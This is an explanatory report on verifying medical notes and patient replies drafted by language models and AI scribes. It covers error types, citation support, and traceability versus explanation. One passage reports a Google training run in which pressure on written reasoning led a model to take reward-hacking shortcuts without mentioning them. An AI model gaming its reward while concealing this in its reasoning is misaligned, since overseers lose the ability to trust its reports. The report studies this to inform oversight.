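# Checking the safety and accuracy of medical text written by language models

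## How language models write clinical documents

Clinical documents record a patient's care, such as the note a doctor writes after a visit or the summary sent with a patient who leaves hospital. Clinicians used to type or dictate them. Since about 2023, more and more clinicians have let a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, write a first version, which they then correct and sign. Language models also write replies to the messages that patients send through a clinic's website. A text is a draft until a clinician approves it, and its source is the material the model wrote it from, such as a recording, a transcript or the patient's record.

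Many of these drafts come from ambient scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the note from it. A scribe has to interpret a conversation as well as transcribe it, whereas dictation software only transcribes what a clinician dictates. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* therefore cautions against applying older findings about speech recognition directly to scribes.

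### From the recording to the signed note

KFF Health News described a visit of this kind at a Penn Internal Medicine practice in Media, Pennsylvania. At the end of the 30-minute appointment, the doctor showed the patient a note with separate sections for her medical history, the examination, and a plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes.

*Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from conversation to note in an open-source scribe, including the version that emergency doctors in Alberta, Canada, began using in November 2024. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) outlines much the same sequence for a private hospital network in Spain. An arthritis visit like the one in Pennsylvania could go wrong at any of these steps.

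To make a note with an AI scribe, the doctor asks for consent, starts the app recording and carries on with the visit. In US military hospitals, the doctor can pause the recording at any time or add to it later if laboratory results come in, according to the Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026). The software captures only what people say aloud. If the doctor presses on a swollen knuckle and keeps quiet, the finding is lost, so doctors who use a scribe have to narrate the examination. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), called this "a little weird if you have never done that before" in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). The review in that headline, by Lucas Seuren and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, also lists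 gestures, facial expressions and silences among the things that are lost. If a patient pauses for a long time before saying she takes her tablets, the note will include only her answer.

Next, a speech-recognition model turns the sound into a transcript. One misheard word can reverse a statement. Clinicians have reported "did" in place of "did not" (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026, *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*). The software can also attribute a remark to the wrong person, so that a husband's comment about his own tablets becomes part of his wife's history. In the Alberta system, the language model works from the transcript, not the sound, so it has little chance of detecting either mistake.

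The software then combines the transcript with written instructions and a template. Berta offers templates for a full visit, a narrative or a handover to another doctor, and 42% of the Alberta users customized at least one. The template affects what the model includes in the note. A handover template might lead it to omit the hot flashes, and one with a heading for family history might lead it to write an entry there even if nobody talked about family.

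The language model (GPT-4o, in Alberta) writes the draft from all this. *AI Scribes*, an editorial by Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), cites a comparison in which commercial products took about a minute to write up a 15-minute encounter. It also warns that a scribe may add a medication that nobody mentioned, or leave out an important detail to keep the note short.

Finally, the clinician reads the draft, edits it and moves it into the patient's record. The Alberta doctors do this by copy and paste, which creates a small risk of pasting into the wrong chart. Inattention is a larger risk. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it, and Wachter doubts that anyone who has read 49 good notes will read the next one carefully.

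Once a doctor signs the draft, it becomes part of the permanent record. Notes from US military hospitals, for example, follow service members when they move to the care of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro call AI scribes a "gateway technology" because other systems, including other AI tools, will work from the notes. An error the doctor misses can therefore end up in the source for a later summary. Alberta's health service keeps the audio, the text and the audit trail on its own systems, so staff can look up what a note came from, but they cannot see how the model turned the transcript into a particular sentence.

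### Discharge summaries and replies to patients

A language model writes a discharge summary by condensing the record of a hospital stay, without a recording to work from. A stay of a week or two can leave hundreds of entries in the record, including nursing notes, test results, drug orders, scan reports and the opinions of visiting specialists. Software passes some or all of these to the model, which has to select what the next doctor needs to know.

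The order of events matters much more here than in a visit note. Suppose the hospital gives a patient a blood thinner on admission, stops it before an operation and restarts it afterwards at a lower dose. All the entries are correct, but only the last dose belongs on the list of medicines to take home. Entries can also contradict one another. Doctors often copy text from one day's note to the next, so a single old mistake may appear a dozen times and look well supported.

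Part of the answer to a patient's message may not be in the source. Suppose a man asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his new blood-pressure tablets. His record shows which tablets he takes but probably not whether the two drugs can be safely combined, so the model answers that from medical knowledge it acquired in training. Someone who checked the draft line by line against his record could confirm the name of the tablets, but would need a pharmacology reference or their own knowledge to check the advice about combining them with ibuprofen.

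### Writing word by word

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. For a visit note, that text includes the instructions, the transcript and any part of the note already written. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "The patient denies chest", a model might give "pain" a probability of 95% and "tightness" 3%, with the remaining 2% spread across thousands of other tokens.

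Those probabilities come from training. Developers give the model an enormous amount of text, and a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well. Further training rewards answers that follow instructions and that human or automated graders prefer. The trained model has a great deal of medical knowledge and can reproduce the phrasing of a clinical note almost perfectly.

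Good phrasing is therefore poor evidence that a note is accurate. "Denies chest pain" is a stock phrase in medical notes, so a model is likely to produce it whether or not the doctor asked about chest pain. The transcript shifts the probabilities towards what people actually said, usually far enough for the model to get it right, but the basic procedure doesn't compare the finished sentence with the recording. Newer models can write out some reasoning before they answer, and a vendor can add a separate check afterwards. Either may catch mistakes, but any that remain will still read smoothly.

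Models also differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions from many fields and allows them to decline. It then calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in late October this share was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The company's November article on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reported 59% for that model. In September, the company had reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92%.

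These percentages are most relevant to replies to patients, where a model may have to rely on what it learned in training. They can't be read as error rates for medical notes, because the test gives the model no transcript or record to work from and the percentages leave out every question the model got right.

### Who uses these tools, and why

By early 2026, many American physicians were using AI to draft clinical documents. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 28% of physicians reported using AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The share who reported using it to draft replies to patients was 19%, up from 9% in 2024.

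Adoption is much higher at some institutions. About 70% of UCSF's physicians use a scribe, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026). *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 4,800 Cleveland Clinic clinicians have used a scribe in more than 3.5 million encounters, though some of its authors work for the company that supplies the scribe. At the Spanish network, the share of outpatient visits using the scribe rose from 2.7% in September 2024 to about 31% at the end of 2025. The Defense Health Agency tried its scribe with about 400 providers in late 2025 and extended it to military hospitals and clinics worldwide in 2026.

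The share of British general practitioners (GPs) who use a scribe is less certain. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs in September and October 2025 and found that 40% were using one. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, found that 14% were. The month or two between the surveys cannot explain a gap that large. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company and paid each GP £20, and their sample was younger and more male than the profession. But reweighting the answers by sex and job role raised the share slightly, to 43%. The other survey recruited through the website Doctors.net.uk, and the most likely explanation is that the two surveys attracted different kinds of GP. The true share could be anywhere between the two estimates.

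Official policy in England encourages wider use of AI notetaking. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced a registry of 19 suppliers in January and urged NHS organisations to use it. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes a national rollout that will start with hospital appointments that need no overnight stay. One regional deployment covers 70,000 clinicians, 15 hospital trusts and 1,239 GP practices, according to HSJ's *NHSE region signs AI scribe deal covering 15 trusts*.

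Health systems buy scribes mainly to save time and to relieve exhausted staff. NHS England cites savings of up to two or three minutes per consultation, but measured savings tend to be modest. Medical Economics summarises a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems, in which those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Wachter thinks the main benefit is that doctors are happier and stay in their jobs. Another study put the extra revenue at about $3,044 per physician per year, roughly what the tool costs.

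The best evidence on how AI scribes affect physicians' time and burnout comes from a randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla or their usual way of working for two months. Compared with the usual-care group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by a statistically insignificant 1.7% with DAX. Scores for burnout and workload suggested some improvement with either product. Physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

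### Four measures

The trial's 9.5% is an estimate from 238 physicians, and a different 238 would have produced a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For Nabla the interval ran from a cut of 1.8% to a cut of 17.2%, so the saving could be trivial or substantial. For DAX it ran from a cut of 9.4% to an increase of 5.9%. That range includes zero, so the trial does not show that DAX saved any time. A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If a study's reviewers overlook half the errors, the interval around their error rate will be centred on the wrong number, however narrow it is.

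Two further figures measure how well a checker, whether a clinician or a program, performs. The detection rate is the share of flawed drafts it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts it flags. If 40 of 200 drafts contain an error and a checker flags 30 of those 40, its detection rate is 75%. If it also flags 16 of the 160 sound drafts, its false-alarm rate is 10%.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, many of the flagged drafts can be sound. In this example, 16 of the 46 flagged drafts, about a third, have nothing wrong with them. If only 4 of the 200 drafts were flawed, the same checker would flag 3 of them along with about 20 sound ones. A clinician who kept finding no errors in flagged drafts might soon stop checking them.

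Both rates assume that somebody knows which drafts are flawed, and reviewers often disagree about that. Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 drafts and mark 10 as flawed. They both mark 5 of the same drafts and both leave 85 unmarked, so they agree on 90 of the 100. If each had marked 10 drafts at random, they would still agree on 82 on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), because both would leave most drafts unmarked. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Although the doctors agree on 90% of the drafts, each marks only half of those the other considers flawed.

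## Why a traceable text can still be wrong

Detection rates, false-alarm rates and kappa all describe how people or programs judge a finished draft. Looking up the recording behind a sentence, or understanding how the model produced it, doesn't replace that judgment, because the sentence can still be false. A hospital might hope to rely on this information instead, since reading drafts takes time.

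### Opaque, explained and traceable

A text is traceable when its inputs, the model version, the instructions and the supporting passages are on record. It is explained when someone can give a true account of why the model produced it. Language models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow their steps from input to output well enough to explain a particular result. An engineer could print out every multiplication behind the words "denies chest pain", but a doctor could not learn from the printout why the model produced those words.

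A text can have one of these properties without the others. A letter that a medical secretary types from dictation is traceable if the clinic keeps the tape, even though nobody can follow what happens in the secretary's brain. If a record system fills in "heart sounds normal" unless the doctor changes it, everyone can explain how the phrase got into the note, but it is still wrong if the patient has a murmur that the doctor never listened for. An accurate draft may be neither explained nor traceable if the vendor keeps no log of how its software made it.

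In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) state that traceability does not guarantee the truth of online health information. They also distinguish traceability from auditability, which means being able to examine the records of a process afterwards, and from transparency, the broader disclosure of information about a system. For example, a company could publish a long description of its scribe without giving doctors a way to check a single sentence.

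### The argument for checking the text

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trace shows where a text came from.
2. A text can come from the right place and misstate it.
3. An explanation of how a process produced a text, even a true explanation, does not establish that the text is correct.
4. So neither a trace nor an explanation can replace a comparison of the text with the facts it reports.

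The claim about explanations needs a qualification. Suppose a simple program copies a patient's weight from a digital scale into the note. Anyone who has read the program knows that the two numbers match without looking at either. Understanding the process does establish that the copy is right, because the explanation amounts to a proof that the program never alters the number. (The scale may still be faulty.)

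Nobody has a proof of that kind for a language model. Engineers can say roughly that the model computed a high probability for these words, given this transcript, but that is equally true of correct and incorrect sentences.

### A splint that nobody applied

A text can be traced to the right part of its source and still misstate it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a clinician who proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb and wrist still, then immediately changed course: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe's note included the entry "Thumb spica applied". A second scribe made the same kind of mistake with the same consultation, and the entry sometimes contradicted the plan further down the note.

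Suppose the software had linked every sentence to the transcript. The link beside "Thumb spica applied" would open the line where the clinician proposed the splint. The clinician did say those words, and the model very probably drew on them, but the sentence would still be false. A doctor who clicked, saw "thumb spica" and moved on would have accepted the error. To catch it, the doctor would have to read the next line as well and notice the change of mind.

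Fox and colleagues could not fit this mistake into the published schemes for classifying scribe errors. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so the note did not invent it, and the note did not simply turn a "no" into a "yes". All the examples come from that one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show that the mistake can happen, but not how often.

Similar mistakes can happen with hospital records. The patient who restarted a blood thinner at a lower dose after an operation still has the order for the original dose in the record. A discharge summary could list the original dose and link correctly to that order, and the patient could go home taking too much.

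### How often sources support medical statements

A link can also lead to a passage that does not support the sentence. Researchers have measured this mostly in answers to health questions, where a model cites web pages, journal articles or guidelines. Their results therefore apply more to replies to patients than to visit notes, where a scribe has only one transcript to cite. Peng and Feng separate three questions about such a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation.

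Even the details of a reference may be wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared ChatGPT-5's references for orthopaedic recommendations with the entries in PubMed, the main index of medical journals. Only 49.34% matched in full. The comparison counted a small typing error the same as a badly wrong reference, so the rest were not all invented. But it did not test whether the articles supported the recommendations, so 49.34% is an upper limit on the share of usable citations.

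The best-known study of whether sources support a model's statements is Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their program, SourceCheckup, generates questions like those people post on medical forums and collects a model's answers and sources. It then splits each answer into statements and checks each one against the sources. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the checking model's judgements matched the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

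Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the answers. Even with GPT-4o using web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one such statement.

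Those models are now old, but newer systems have the same problem. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. An automatic classifier compared 12,175 statements with their cited pages and found support for 47.1%. The classifier was stricter than the human coders who checked a sample of its work, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

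Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether better-supported overviews were more accurate. GPT-4.1 graded each overview against criteria that physicians had written for the question it answered. The grades for accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation with the share of supported statements (0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

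This result is weaker evidence against citations than it seems, because 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content, and a citation can only support what an answer contains. Mistakes by the classifier would also make any real relationship harder to detect. Still, a reader who used the citations to guess which overviews were good would have done no better than chance.

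Word-for-word quotations should let readers check a claim against its evidence on the spot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this approach with 14 models and 222 questions generated from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave each model the relevant sections and told it to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked that the quoted words appeared in the guideline. An LLM judge (a language model instructed to assess text) then decided whether the quotation supported every point of the claim. Two of the researchers also labelled 70 cases, and their agreement with the judge (kappa) was 0.86 and 0.81.

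| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Claims supported once the judge searched everything the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

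Most of the larger models quoted accurately but claimed more than the quotation supported. One answer from Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. The last column of the table suggests that many such details were in the guideline sections and that the model had chosen too short a quotation, but a reader with only the quotation couldn't have known that.

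The conditions favoured the models because the guidelines contained an answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a fully supported claim may be clinically wrong, for instance because the guideline is out of date, and that a poorly supported claim may be right.

### Citations and reasoning after the fact

A model might answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct, because the document supports the statement, but unfaithful, because the model did not rely on the document. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and found a rate of roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.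 Further training that rewarded correct answers did not lower that rate.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that an unfaithful citation can't be spotted by comparing the answer with the document alone. The paper instead tests whether changing particular components inside the model can add missing citations or suppress spurious ones.

Faithfulness hardly matters to a doctor checking a note, because a passage that supports a sentence does so however the software found it. In the splint note, the link is probably faithful, but it leads to something the clinician took back. Faithfulness matters much more to someone investigating an error, because an unfaithful citation directs them to text that played no part in the error.

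The reasoning that newer models write before they answer raises the same difficulty. It is more text from the same model, and training can make it a less accurate account of what the model does, even though it reads like an explanation and a vendor could store it with each note.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example. Google analysed a small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training directly on written reasoning. The analysis covered reward hacking, which means earning a high grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

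According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the training procedure, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

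Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement. One small run can't show how often a scribe's reasoning would mislead a doctor, but it does mean that reasoning such as "the medication list matches the transcript" is poor evidence that the scribe compared the two.

### Whether medicine needs explanations

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that a medical AI system's accuracy should usually matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. Medical theories are often incomplete or mistaken, so a treatment with a satisfying explanation may not work. London preferred careful tests of how well a system performs a defined task.

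In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor has good reason to believe a system's output if the system reliably produces correct results, a position they call computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the software, checks that its results hold up when conditions vary, its record of success and failure, and expert knowledge. They doubt that transparency can justify belief in an output, because a second program that explains the first would need its own justification. They also hold that a reliable output does not by itself settle what a doctor should do for a patient.

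Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised the available explanation methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). One common method colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a program's diagnosis. The coloured patch may lie over the right part of the lung without showing what the program detected there, and doctors tend to assume the program detected what they would have looked for. Readers may make much the same assumption about a link to a transcript. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing, including on data from other places, and consider explanation methods more useful for developing and auditing systems than for making decisions about individual patients.

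On the other side, Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, want explainability standards for scribes. They argue that established medical knowledge does not constrain the underlying neural networks, so it is hard to understand how a scribe reaches its conclusions or to predict when it will make mistakes. They see promise in methods that highlight which parts of a conversation most influenced an entry, but accept that these need further validation for clinical documents. They also call for independent tests of accuracy. Neither side proposes replacing testing with explanation, so the disagreement is mostly about what explanation would add.

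London, Durán and Jongsma, and Ghassemi and colleagues wrote mainly about systems that diagnose or predict. Their case is stronger for clinical documents in one respect, because anyone with a recording of the visit can check a visit note as soon as the model has written it, while a prediction that a patient will have a stroke within five years can take years to check.

### Three objections

Links could make that check very quick, because a doctor who doubts a sentence can click and read a line or two instead of replaying a 15-minute recording. This should work well for some fabrications. If a draft contains "denies chest pain" and nobody mentioned chest pain, the software will have nothing suitable to link to.

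A scribe saves less time if the doctor has to click on every statement to check it. If a note contains 40 statements and each takes five seconds to check, the checking would take more than three minutes and cancel the two or three minutes per consultation that NHS England cites as the benefit of a scribe. Doctors will therefore check only some statements, and clicking on those statements cannot show them a fact that the draft leaves out.

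Links may also discourage checking. Some of the doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* looked at which sources a model had used and felt reassured. The splint note would pass that test, since its source is the consultation itself. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is laborious, seeing citations may lead people to stop checking. They have not tested the idea, and experiments are needed to find out whether links help reviewers in practice.

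Explanations can expose failures that no test sample would show. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case from the 1990s, when researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. More test data of the same kind would have confirmed the rule. The researchers saw the problem because they could read the rule, and they turned down a more accurate neural network for fear that it had learned similar patterns that they could not see.

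Some understanding of how scribes work also helps predict their errors. Anyone who knows that Alberta's language model never receives the audio can predict, without having seen an example, that misheard words will often go undetected. Someone who understood how a model handles changes of mind in conversation might have predicted the splint error too.

But testers still have to check a prediction like that. They could write 50 consultations in which the clinician retracts an order, run them through the scribe and count how many retracted orders appear in the notes. Understanding how the model works helps them design a better test, but it doesn't show that any particular note is right. And nobody yet understands language models well enough to list all their weak points in advance.

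Doctors have reason to check each note a scribe writes, even if the scribe has done well in trials, though London's examples might seem to suggest otherwise. Doctors don't test each aspirin tablet before giving it to a patient, but the tablets are all meant to be the same, whereas every note is new. A vendor can also change a scribe's model or instructions overnight, while a drug remains the same compound.

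Although lithium is a fixed compound, doctors keep measuring its level in a patient's blood because a dose that suits one person can poison another. The comparison supports using a tool that nobody can explain, provided someone keeps checking its results. Whether to check every note or only a sample depends on how often errors occur and how much harm they do.

### What a trace is good for

A trace is most immediately useful for finding the passage to check. Topaz and colleagues give Amazon's HealthScribe as an example of a product with references back to the transcript. Such references could be more useful if they were designed to show more context. For example, a link that opened several lines around the words "thumb spica" would show the retraction on the same screen. Zhang and colleagues found that most models chose better evidence, to varying degrees, when instructed to support every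 point of a claim with quotations.

A trace also helps people investigate an error. Suppose the patient's next doctor asks what happened to the splint. If the recording contains the word "not" and the transcript lacks it, the speech recognition failed. If the transcript is right and the draft is wrong, the language model failed. If the draft was right and the signed note is wrong, someone introduced the mistake while editing. Each failure needs a different fix. If the clinic has deleted the recording, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the speech recognition failed or the clinician misspoke.

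With version records, a hospital can tell when the model changes. Fox and colleagues had no version identifier for any of the three products they audited, so they could give only the dates of their notes, most from August 2026 and the rest from a pilot in June. A hospital without version identifiers might test a scribe in June, see complaints rise in August and be unable to tell whether the vendor had changed the model or doctors had become quicker to report mistakes. If the hospital stores the model version, instructions and template with each note, its staff can compare drafts from before and after a change and repeat their tests after each one.

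## What counts as an error, and how harm is graded

A hospital that compares an AI scribe's drafts from before and after an update has to decide which mismatches with the consultation are errors and which errors matter. Two careful doctors can check the same sentence against the same transcript and disagree about whether it is wrong, let alone whether it could hurt anyone.

### Four kinds of error

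Audits of AI scribes often sort errors into omissions, additions, wrong outputs, and irrelevant or misplaced text. This scheme comes from *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues, 2025). *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) gives short definitions, such as defining misplaced text as output that is technically correct but not appropriate in its clinical context.

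An addition that nothing in the source supports is a fabrication. A wrong output usually misreports something the source does contain, so distortion is a clearer name for it. The audit of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues, which used recorded and scripted consultations but no real patients, has examples of all four kinds:

- Fabrication: a patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. The note's medication list had nifedipine instead, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.
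- Distortion: a clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note had "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose.
- Omission: a clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered. The note contained a prescription but nothing about allergies.
- Misplaced text: during a telephone call, a clinician remarked that they would normally examine the patient at this point and couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash.

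Reviewers can count and classify the same errors differently. The nifedipine entry is a fabrication and the missing ibuprofen is an omission, so one reviewer might count one error and another might count two. Fox and colleagues classify the telephone examination as an addition because the note describes an examination that never took place. A reviewer who looked only at the description of the rash might find all of it in the transcript and conclude that it was under the wrong heading. Addition seems the better label, since the next doctor will assume that a clinician saw the rash.

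Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, divide errors more finely. They all worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes clinical notes, and they named their framework CREOLA. They call any unsupported text a hallucination and split hallucinations into four types:

- A fabrication has no basis in the transcript.
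- A negation denies something clinically relevant. One note had "No other significant symptoms" for a patient who had reported feeling tired and hot.
- A causality error supplies a cause that nobody gave. One note described chest pain as "possibly stress related", although the doctor had not linked it to stress.
- A contextual error mixes up separate topics. One note moved the mould in a patient's home to the patient's workplace.

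They sort omissions by subject: the current problem, the patient's background (including medicines and allergies), or the explanation and plan. One note left out the doctor's instruction to call back immediately if a pregnancy test was positive.

The finer types help reviewers know what to look for. In a causality error, both facts can be correct but the link between them invented, so a reviewer who checks facts one at a time may miss it. A negation error can make a note contradict itself, and a later reader who wasn't present can't tell which version is right.

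### Faithful to the source, true of the patient

A draft is faithful if it matches its source and true if it matches the facts about the patient. The two usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a note can accurately report what an interpreter said and still be wrong about the patient. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five scripted visits as patient, clinician and interpreter, and the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. In one visit, the interpreter heard in Spanish that a boy's throat itched and said in English that it was burning. Both AI scribes in the study wrote that he had a burning sensation in his throat. A doctor who spoke only English could replay the recording, hear the word "burning" and approve the error.

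One scribe copied 11 of the 20 interpreting mistakes into its notes, and the other copied 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient were much more likely to reach the notes (8 and 10 out of 10) than mistakes in interpreting the clinician (3 and 2 out of 10). The sample is tiny and the tests date from August 2025, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that both products copied mistakes. This kind of error can also happen without an interpreter. If a patient misremembers the dose of a tablet, a note that faithfully records what they said will contain the wrong dose.

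A draft can also be true without being faithful to its source. One doctor who reviewed notes for Asgari and colleagues marked an assessment of a chronic cough as a minor hallucination because it was "not explicitly mentioned but accurate".

A denial in the interpreter study is harder to classify. The clinician asked about black stools and bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient answered no. Both notes recorded that he denied black stools too. Even if his stools were normal, the notes misreport the conversation. This matters because black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, and the next doctor would believe that somebody had asked about them. Rabotin and colleagues counted such denials as interpreter mistakes that the scribe had passed on. If they had counted them as the scribe's inventions, the totals would have been 9 and 11.

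In another visit, the clinician recommended two painkiller tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six hours, as the clinician had said, but a patient who followed the interpreter could take six doses a day while the record showed four.

Anyone who has the recording and understands the languages spoken can check whether a note is faithful to it, but checking whether the note is true may require examining the patient or telephoning a pharmacy. The studies by Fox and colleagues and by Asgari and colleagues measured faithfulness, so an error that began with the patient or an interpreter would not appear in their counts.

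### When an inference is an error

Suppose a psychiatrist asks a patient whether he ever hears things that other people don't, and he replies, "No, nothing weird like that." The psychiatrist would probably want the note to read "denies auditory hallucinations", the usual way to record that answer, even though neither of them used those words. Whether the phrase counts as an error depends on how much interpretation the standard allows.

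*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of standard can change an error rate. Its authors work for Augnito, a clinical documentation vendor with a commercial interest in a standard that counts fewer errors. They had a language model write notes from 100 anonymised consultations, then ran two versions of an LLM judge on every claim in the notes. The first version flagged anything that nobody had directly stated. The second accepted paraphrases, alternative names for the same drug, and inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, but still had to flag invented doses, tests that nobody had mentioned, and contradictions.

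The average share of claims flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged. The drop cannot be attributed entirely to the new rule on inference, because the second judge could also look up medical terms and drug names and search all sections of the note for support. The similar averages also don't show that the judge and the humans flagged the same claims.

The first judge's mistakes are a good argument for the looser rule. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. Doctors wouldn't call either an error. A note that only repeated the patient's words would be faithful but of little use, and Vachhani and colleagues warn that developers who penalise valid inference may end up with a scribe that leaves out clinically necessary reasoning.

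One argument against it comes from the same paper's sample consultation. A man has burning stomach pain and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never says that he has an ulcer. The assessment in the note begins "Peptic ulcer disease", and the second judge accepted this as a valid inference. Yet the paper's example of a good inference is "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease). By omitting "likely", the note turns a suspicion the doctor was still testing into a diagnosis.

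The second judge also accepted a plan to consider referring the man to a stomach specialist if his symptoms persisted. This is standard care, but the doctor never mentioned it. The man said he used to smoke, for about fifteen years, and the note recorded "a 15 pack-year history", which is correct only if he smoked a pack a day.

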